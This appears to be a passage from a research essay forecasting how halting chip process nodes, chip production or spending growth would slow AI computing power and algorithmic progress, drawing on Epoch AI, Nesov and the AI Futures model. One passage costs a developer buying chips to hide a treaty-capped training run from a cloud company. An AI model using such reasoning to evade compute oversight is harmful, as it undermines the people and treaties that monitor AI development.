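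The sales figure starts in 2024, while the price-performance figure runs from 2023 to 2025, but other data give a similar result. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending tripled in 2024 and rose 1.6-fold in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, although this includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

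Single years can look quite different. In 2025, when most buyers switched to Blackwell, price-performance rose by 91% and contributed more than spending did.

Spending matters even more for the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the computing used in these runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Hardware therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

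If new nodes stopped, the growth lost would depend on how much of the 1.49-fold yearly gain comes from the manufacturing process. TSMC's roadmap implies that the process contributes 18% a year, while Dally's factor of 3 in 12 years implies about 10%. Without that contribution, the yearly gain would be 1.26-fold by TSMC's figure or 1.36-fold by Dally's. Multiplying by 1.7 gives total growth of 2.1-fold to 2.3-fold a year.

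AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* divides growth differently, into performance per unit of chip area (1.35-fold a year) and the area of chips produced (1.65-fold). One forecaster attributes a factor of 1.25 within that 1.35 to denser transistors and only 1.1 to design. On those figures, growth would drop from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year if density stopped rising. But the 1.25 is a past rate, and TSMC expects density to rise by only about 7% a year between N2 and A14, so most of that drop will happen even if nobody imposes a freeze.

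### A ten-year example

Suppose today's rates last for ten years. The table leaves out spending and shows only how much more computing a dollar would buy.

| What continues | Yearly gain in price-performance | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New nodes and new designs | 49% | 54 times |
| New designs only, if the process was adding 10% a year | 36% | 22 times |
| New designs only, if the process was adding 18% a year | 26% | 10 times |
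| Neither | 0% | None |

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A Blackwell chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, assumes that training uses 40% of that. A run at the cap would then take about 32 chip-years, or 190 chips working for two months. Nesov estimates that each chip costs about $55,000, including networking, buildings and power equipment.

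A developer who already owns the chips and spreads their cost over five years would spend about $350,000 on the run, excluding electricity. A developer who had to buy all 190 chips for the run, perhaps to hide the work from a cloud company, would need about $10.4 million.

| What continues for ten years | Cost of using the chips | Cost of buying the chips |
|---|---|---|
| New nodes and new designs | $6,500 | $190,000 |
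| New designs only | $16,000–34,000 | $0.5–1 million |
| Neither | $350,000 | $10.4 million |

So even if transistor scaling ended on its own and algorithms did not improve, a small company could afford the hardware for this run after ten years.

These figures are rough. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's growth rate, the 54-fold gain over ten years could be anywhere from 22-fold to 159-fold. The example also assumes that buildings and networking get cheaper as quickly as chips do. Nesov's own figures suggest that the cost of whole systems has been falling slightly more slowly, with a dollar buying about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before.

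Design gains may also run out. At 36% a year, designers would take only seven and a half years to use up the tenfold efficiency gain that Dally still expects. Part of that gain would come from shorter number formats, which Epoch AI's measure doesn't count as an improvement.

Another weakness of the estimate for new nodes is that both the 18% and the 10% measure computing per watt, not computing per dollar. If N2 transistors cost as much as N3 ones, new nodes may add less than that to computing per dollar, and losing them would matter less than the tables suggest. New nodes would still add some computing per dollar, since a denser chip does more work with the same packaging and networking.

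Even in the bottom row, prices could fall once if competition removed avoidable profit margins. According to an estimate in a reply to Nesov's post, these margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a complete training system. Without them, a dollar would buy up to about 2.5 times as much computing, even with no technical progress.

### How long can spending keep rising?

Spending can't grow 1.7-fold a year for another decade, because it would rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about $35 trillion in 2035, more than the US economy now produces in a year.

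Nesov expects the limit to arrive around 2028. Between 2022 and 2026, the largest training systems became about 160 times as powerful, growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, while their cost grew by a factor of 2.35 a year. A system completed in 2026 costs about $25 billion. If the trend continued, one completed in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers just about plausible. One completed in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

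Once budgets stop growing, AI computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that training systems would become 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, but would need another 22 years for a second 2,000-fold increase. If new process nodes stopped as well, the second increase would take 31 to 44 years, depending on how much new nodes had been contributing to price-performance.

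In the replies, another forecaster thinks this exaggerates the slowdown, because fabs would keep expanding even if each buyer's budget levelled off. The forecaster multiplies growth in chip production (1.3-fold a year) by growth in performance per chip area (1.2-fold a year) to get 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepts that the largest companies would gradually get richer, and now expects the second 2,000-fold increase to end around 2045 instead of 2050. Both still expect growth to slow to less than half its recent rate.

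Analysts now forecast something similar for the big cloud companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. These are forecasts rather than company plans, but if they are right, spending will contribute almost nothing to growth in computing power after 2027.

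Cash is the immediate problem. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' operating cash flow grew by only 23% a year, and that their capital spending was on course to overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. According to FactSet (2026), the companies are turning to debt, share sales and large leases to cover the difference.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, an AI developer that had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. The largest deal pays for $34.5 billion of Google's TPU systems. Broadcom, which helps supply those chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rate is 5.75% on the $24 billion tranche with this protection and 8.5%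 on the $4.5 billion without it.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which also weakens Nesov's assumption that AI might not earn enough to justify bigger systems. But Google guarantees part of the data-centre debt, and suppliers can't guarantee unlimited amounts of their customers' debt. On current trends, Google's parent Alphabet will be spending more than its operations bring in by early 2027.

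Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. In 2022 CSET argued that expensive training, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow the growth in computing used for AI, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Growth was slower than in the 2010s, but developers still increased the computing used in their largest training runs about fivefold a year.

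The end of transistor scaling would matter more if spending levelled off. While spending grows 1.7-fold a year, the end of scaling would cut total growth in computing power only from 2.5-fold a year to between 2.1-fold and 2.3-fold. With flat spending, it would cut growth from 49% a year to between 26% and 36%.

### Lead times, memory and electricity

Large projects also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would scale up in steps and wait to see whether each one paid off before funding the next. The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger:

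| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

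Each tenfold increase adds about a year. By this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, although Epoch AI says the effect could be only half as large.

Builders have since moved faster than some of those forecasts. The 2025 article forecast that Meta's Hyperion site would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years among the sites it tracked in 2025.

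Industry-wide sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, but growth has already slowed to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

Memory is a tighter limit than transistors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while processor dies did not. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the Korean manufacturer expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, and that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026) reports that Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years, because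 complex manufacturing limits how quickly new factories can add supply.

Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some caution. In July, Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) reported that investors were worried about a glut. A glut would make AI chips cheaper to build even if processors stopped improving.

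Limited electricity would do the most to worsen the effects of an end to transistor scaling. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but connecting such sites to the grid is getting harder. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that new transmission lines and grid connections can take years. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity will come online.

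Local opposition adds to the delays. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned US capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity might never have gone ahead anyway, since developers often propose more sites than they build.

When a company can't get more electricity, its computing power grows only as fast as its chips' efficiency. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, that growth is about 29% a year. Without new nodes, it would drop to between 10% and 18% a year. After ten years, the same power supply would run 2.5 to 5 times as much computing as at the start, instead of 13 times.

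### What a production halt would do

None of these brakes stops fabs from making chips, so AI computing power would keep growing even if chips never improved again and buyers never raised their spending. Sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so chips sold in the past year make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power. If manufacturers kept selling that same amount every year and 9% of all chips failed each year, the total would still reach 4.3 times its present size after ten years.

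If production halted and chips failed at the same rate, the stock would shrink to 39% of its present size. The world would therefore have 11 times as much AI computing power after a complete natural stall as after a halt.

The 9% comes from a Meta study of its Llama model, as reported by SpaceDaily. It may overstate chip losses, because a fault that interrupts a training run doesn't always destroy the chip. Goedecke, who collected evidence on chip lifetimes, found a user's account of a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. At that rate, 69% of the stock would survive a ten-year halt. The chips would also be fairly new when the halt began, since a large majority of the total shipped in the past two years, according to Epoch AI.

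A halt limits total computing power, but any one developer could still expand by taking a larger share. Epoch AI reports that the top AI developers don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so they could try to rent or buy more from others. A 10²⁴ FLOP run needs only 190 Blackwell chips for two months, out of a stock equivalent to tens of millions of H100s. A halt would make such a run more expensive if demand for the remaining chips kept growing, but not impossible.

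Most chips stop being useful at the frontier long before they fail, because better chips appear. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs released since 2017 and measured the time from each one's release to the last very large model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

Better chips also make old ones uneconomic for other work. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, a data centre with limited power loses money by running an old chip if a new one could earn several times as much from the same electricity. Even where power is plentiful, the market price of computing can fall until an old chip no longer earns enough to cover its electricity and cooling.

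Slower progress keeps old chips worth running for longer. Suppose a new chip earns 15 times what its electricity costs, and the price of computing falls as quickly as price-performance rises. If price-performance keeps rising at the present 49% a year, the chip's earnings stop covering its electricity after 6.8 years. If transistor scaling ends but chip designs keep improving, that takes 9 to 12 years. If designs stop improving too, the chip is worth running until it breaks.

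Keeping chips in service longer partly offsets the slowdown in new chips. Owners who keep chips for 12 years instead of 7 have up to 70% more of them in service for the same yearly purchases. Longer use also seems technically feasible. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H100 (both cited by Goedecke).

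### Could AI restart transistor scaling?

Transistor scaling may be slowing because each improvement takes more research than the last. If AI systems could do that research cheaply, progress might speed up again.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how much research it takes to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. They added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how much research it paid for. The industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

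A plateau in spending could slow hardware progress further. One commenter on Nesov's post points out that if AI chip sales stopped growing, research budgets at companies such as Nvidia would level off too, and hardware gains might fall to nearly zero. Nesov replies that semiconductor advances take many years, so money spent this decade could still produce gains in the 2030s.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that progress could be faster. They describe a feedback loop in chip technology, in which AI systems design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve chips further. They distinguish this from a loop in software and from one in chip production, where AI and robots would build more factories.

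The two papers are compatible. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of chip performance. In the data from Bloom and colleagues, research grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 20 times. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, far more than the loop would need.

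The recent figures are less favourable. The same data imply that research effort grew by about 7% a year. If that has continued, research effort is now growing as fast as density on TSMC's roadmap, so each doubling of research effort brings only about one doubling of density, which is right at the threshold. Energy efficiency grows by 15% to 18% a year, so it still doubles at least twice for each doubling of research effort.

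These ratios also assume that AI could replace everything research budgets pay for. Much of that money buys equipment and test wafers, and a wafer spends months in the fab however quickly an AI system analyses the results. The five to seven years that TSMC needs for a new process also include building the fabs. AI could shorten the research and design stages, but it would save less time on construction unless robots did much of the building.

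Chip design has fewer delays of this kind, because designers can test most ideas in software and have the resulting chips made on an existing process. So AI-run research would probably speed up design gains first. If only about a tenfold gain remains in design, as Dally expects, AI might deliver it in a few years instead of a decade. After that, progress would again depend on new processes or different kinds of hardware.

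Chips are still far below the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, so if scaling slowed because research was expensive, it could speed up again long before chips reached that limit. If governments extended a node freeze to research, they would also have to look for AI systems doing that research in ordinary data centres, and those systems would be much harder to find than a fab.

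## How much would AI progress slow if computing power stopped growing?

If computing power stopped growing, AI would still improve as algorithms became more efficient. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. In several models, software progress falls to roughly half its usual pace or lower. The main exception is if AI systems do the research themselves, because they might speed it up without new chips.

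### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If one method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that passes some test, and a newer method needs a quarter of that, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer can then use a quarter of the computing power to train an equally capable model, or use the same 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older method.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an early measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years. That is a 44-fold gain in efficiency, or about 1.7-fold a year.

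Language models seem to have improved faster, but estimates vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure the gain. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability and plot how much computing successive models needed to reach it. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so such a plot may include only a handful of models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

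The other way is to fit a statistical model that links computing, release dates and test scores. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions, for example that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Central estimates of the efficiency gain from the two approaches range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The essay's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. According to the essay, much of this gain in "algorithmic" efficiency comes from better training data.

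### The falling price of a fixed capability

Those estimates are about training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the price of running a trained model with a given test score fell. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied each price per token by the number of tokens the model used on the test. The price per token alone would be misleading, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

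The authors kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For each test they fitted this equation:

log(price of running the test) = constant + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), which accounts for scores being capped at 100%. The coefficient b₂ measures how quickly the price changes at a fixed score. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% intervals.

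| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price is therefore more likely to come from better technology than from shrinking profit margins. The paper then removes the effect of cheaper hardware, which it estimates at 30% a year, and attributes the remaining gain of about threefold a year to algorithms.

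The result depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The rate also varied with the score, from 31-fold a year for the highest scores to only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Other evidence still points to rapid gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold figure with two other estimates, which imply that the computing power needed halves every six to eight months. In one example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. The cost fell by a factor of about 3, or roughly fivefold a year, including hardware gains.

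By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. When they held the price of running GPQA-Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast as they did without that limit. The difference was much smaller on the other two tests.

### When would a capability cost a thousand times less?

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and price-performance keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.47 each year. At that rate, it would fall to a thousandth of its starting level in log(1,000) ÷ log(4.47), or 4.6 years.

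| What happens | Yearly fall in cost | Years until 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and hardware both keep improving | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| New nodes stop, but chip designs keep improving | 3.8–4.1 times | 4.9–5.2 |
| Hardware price-performance stops improving | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Hardware stops, and algorithms improve at half the logarithmic rate | 1.7 times | 12.6 |

In this example, a node freeze would add only a few months, and even a complete stop to hardware gains would add less than two years. In the bottom row, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as long, so the yearly gain falls from a factor of 3 to a factor of √3, which adds eight years. Most of the benefit of a freeze therefore depends on whether it would also slow research on algorithms.

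### A model in which research needs computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing power. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled human an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the computing power used for AI research and training also grew at a steady rate.

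The argument has five steps:

1. Y = F(A × C). The time horizon Y depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training computing C. The authors don't assume any particular form for the function F.
2. dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Efficiency rises faster when researchers have more computing E for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find.
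3. Growth in Y = γ × (growth in C + growth in A). This follows from the first equation. The factor γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computing rises by 1%.
4. Growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E. Dividing the second equation by A makes the growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast.
5. Growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in total computing. This assumes that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total.

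Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The authors tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computing. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training computing should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families (R²), and 94.9% after the authors corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data.

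This reasonably supports steps 1 and 3, although the authors estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattened slightly at the top. It doesn't test step 2, where they assume that computing power for experiments is the only input to research. The conclusion that a freeze would slow algorithmic progress depends on that step.

The authors then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. They projected that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the horizon is measured by tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, all these delays would be even longer.

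The same proportional rule gives a much smaller effect for a node freeze. While spending on chips keeps rising, a freeze would slow growth in computing power from 2.5-fold a year to between 2.1-fold and 2.3-fold, which would cut the logarithmic growth rate of time horizons by 9% to 19%. If spending had levelled off, the cut would be 23% to 42%.

A complete stop would be far more severe. If E never grows again, the second equation becomes:

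A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here A starts at 1, g is the growth rate just before the stop, and t is the number of years since. Efficiency keeps rising, but no longer exponentially. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If that ratio holds and efficiency is initially tripling each year, a thousandfold improvement would take about 64 years if λ is 0.5, and more than a thousand years if λ is 1.

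Such extreme results come from leaving researchers out of the model. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, with about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving the growth of computing then slows growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. If computing stopped growing completely, that staff growth would eventually sustain an algorithmic gain of about 1.35-fold a year, compounding to a thousandfold in 23 years. On these assumptions, the 12.6 years in the table understates the delay. But the appendix includes only human researchers, and AI labour could grow much faster.

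### Gains that appear only at scale

Computing power may also matter because some algorithms work much better on large training runs. By a widely used estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace where that gain came from.

Researchers took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more training it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the training needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total reduction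 for small models was less than a factor of 100.

The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the two trends continue, Transformers would need about 77 times less at the scale of 2017's models and several hundred times less at the scale of 2023's.

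| Source of the gain at 2023 scale | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two gains grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from using two ideas on ever larger computers.

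These results give a rough estimate of what would have happened if computing power had stopped growing in 2017 but researchers had still made the same discoveries. The Transformer's 77-fold advantage and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each word) would have raised efficiency about 150-fold. That is 7.3 doublings instead of 11.7, or nearly 40% fewer. The real loss could have been larger, because researchers who could never try an idea at scale might not have noticed that it worked well there.

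This comes close to the halved rate in the thousandfold example, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the result depends on extending their trends across several powers of ten. The experiments didn't cover better training data or the later training that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in the computing power used for training, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

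Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A developer with restricted hardware can evidently compensate for much of the disadvantage with better software. But the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best on large models, so they might have helped much less on a small cluster.

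### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, combines these effects in a model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model forecasts milestones in AI progress. One is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is superintelligence, reached when AI is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

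In a forum discussion, one of the model's developers tested what would happen if computing power for both training and experiments stopped growing, using settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group.

| When computing stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

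If computing power stops growing in 2027, the automated coder takes about 12 years to arrive instead of 3, a fourfold slowdown. Larger training runs normally provide about half of AI progress, and that half ends. The other half comes from software research, which slows because it also depends on computing power. In the model, ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many coders only doubles or triples its productivity. At expected growth rates, computing for experiments accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If this computing stops growing, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal rate and averages about half over the first 12 years. Since software is then the only remaining source of progress, AI advances at about a quarter of its usual pace over that period.

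Stopping in 2029 has much less effect than stopping in 2027 because researchers keep the chips they already have. They can still run the same experiments, and they fall behind only as they miss out on chips they would have bought. If computing power for experiments grows two- to threefold a year, researchers have four to nine times as much in 2029 as in 2027, and they are also much closer to the goal.

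A production halt would eventually slow progress more than this test suggests, and a node freeze would slow it much less.

The AI Futures Model's dates are sensitive to its settings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the model's 33 parameters can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Because of this problem, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added other ways to set the target, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

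The forecast dates have also moved much closer since the test. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

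If they are right, stopping the growth of computing in January 2027 would probably have an effect closer to the 2029 row than to the 2027 row. Another estimate from the same group supports this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies spend no more than 15% of their computing on making AI more capable, down from 64% in their example. They estimate that imposing this cap in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. A hardware freeze would initially take no computing away from researchers, so it would probably delay progress by less in the short term.

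### Could AI researchers speed up on fixed hardware?

The strongest case against relying on a freeze is that better software lets the same chips do more research. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If those researchers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the conditions for progress to keep accelerating in this way with no growth in chips or human staff. Each one compares what research produces with how much research it takes:

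efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

As with the feedback loop in chip technology, progress accelerates if returns are above 1. Tadepalli's central figures are a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency and a 2.4-fold yearly increase in research staff. The ratio of their logarithms gives returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling would take about 5% less time than the one before. If returns were 0.8, progress would slow, with each doubling taking about 15% longer than the one before.

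AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise automated researchers would finish their part and wait for people to do the rest. Tadepalli estimates this speed from the growth of time horizons and the mix of short and long tasks in research. The central estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Neither condition is enough alone, because without better efficiency a fixed number of chips would have to cover more tasks.

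Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges for each input, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The 49% isn't the probability of runaway progress, because the ranges reflect disagreement in the published evidence and the data come from a period when humans did most of the research. Acceleration would be more likely if software progress were faster than Tadepalli's figure. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is far higher, although it refers to training.

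The main reply is that AI researchers would still need computing for experiments. Tadepalli counts the computing that runs the researchers but not the computing for experiments and training. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good on small models and fail on large ones. If so, a million AI researchers could propose improvements much faster than a fixed set of chips could test them. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour alone cannot raise research effort more than 15-fold.

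More efficient software would relax this limit somewhat, because the same chips could train more test models of a given quality. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better or find improvements in training data that work at small scales. But if the largest gains appear only in training runs larger than any done so far, these approaches would not fully substitute for more computing power.

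METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against the simplest version of the reply, because AI assistance would have made little difference to the pace of progress if experiments were the only limit on research. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, so its acceleration doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's essay concludes that shortages of computing power make runaway software progress less likely but don't rule it out. It puts the chance of an extreme version, in which automated research makes software 100,000 times as efficient within a year, at about 15%.
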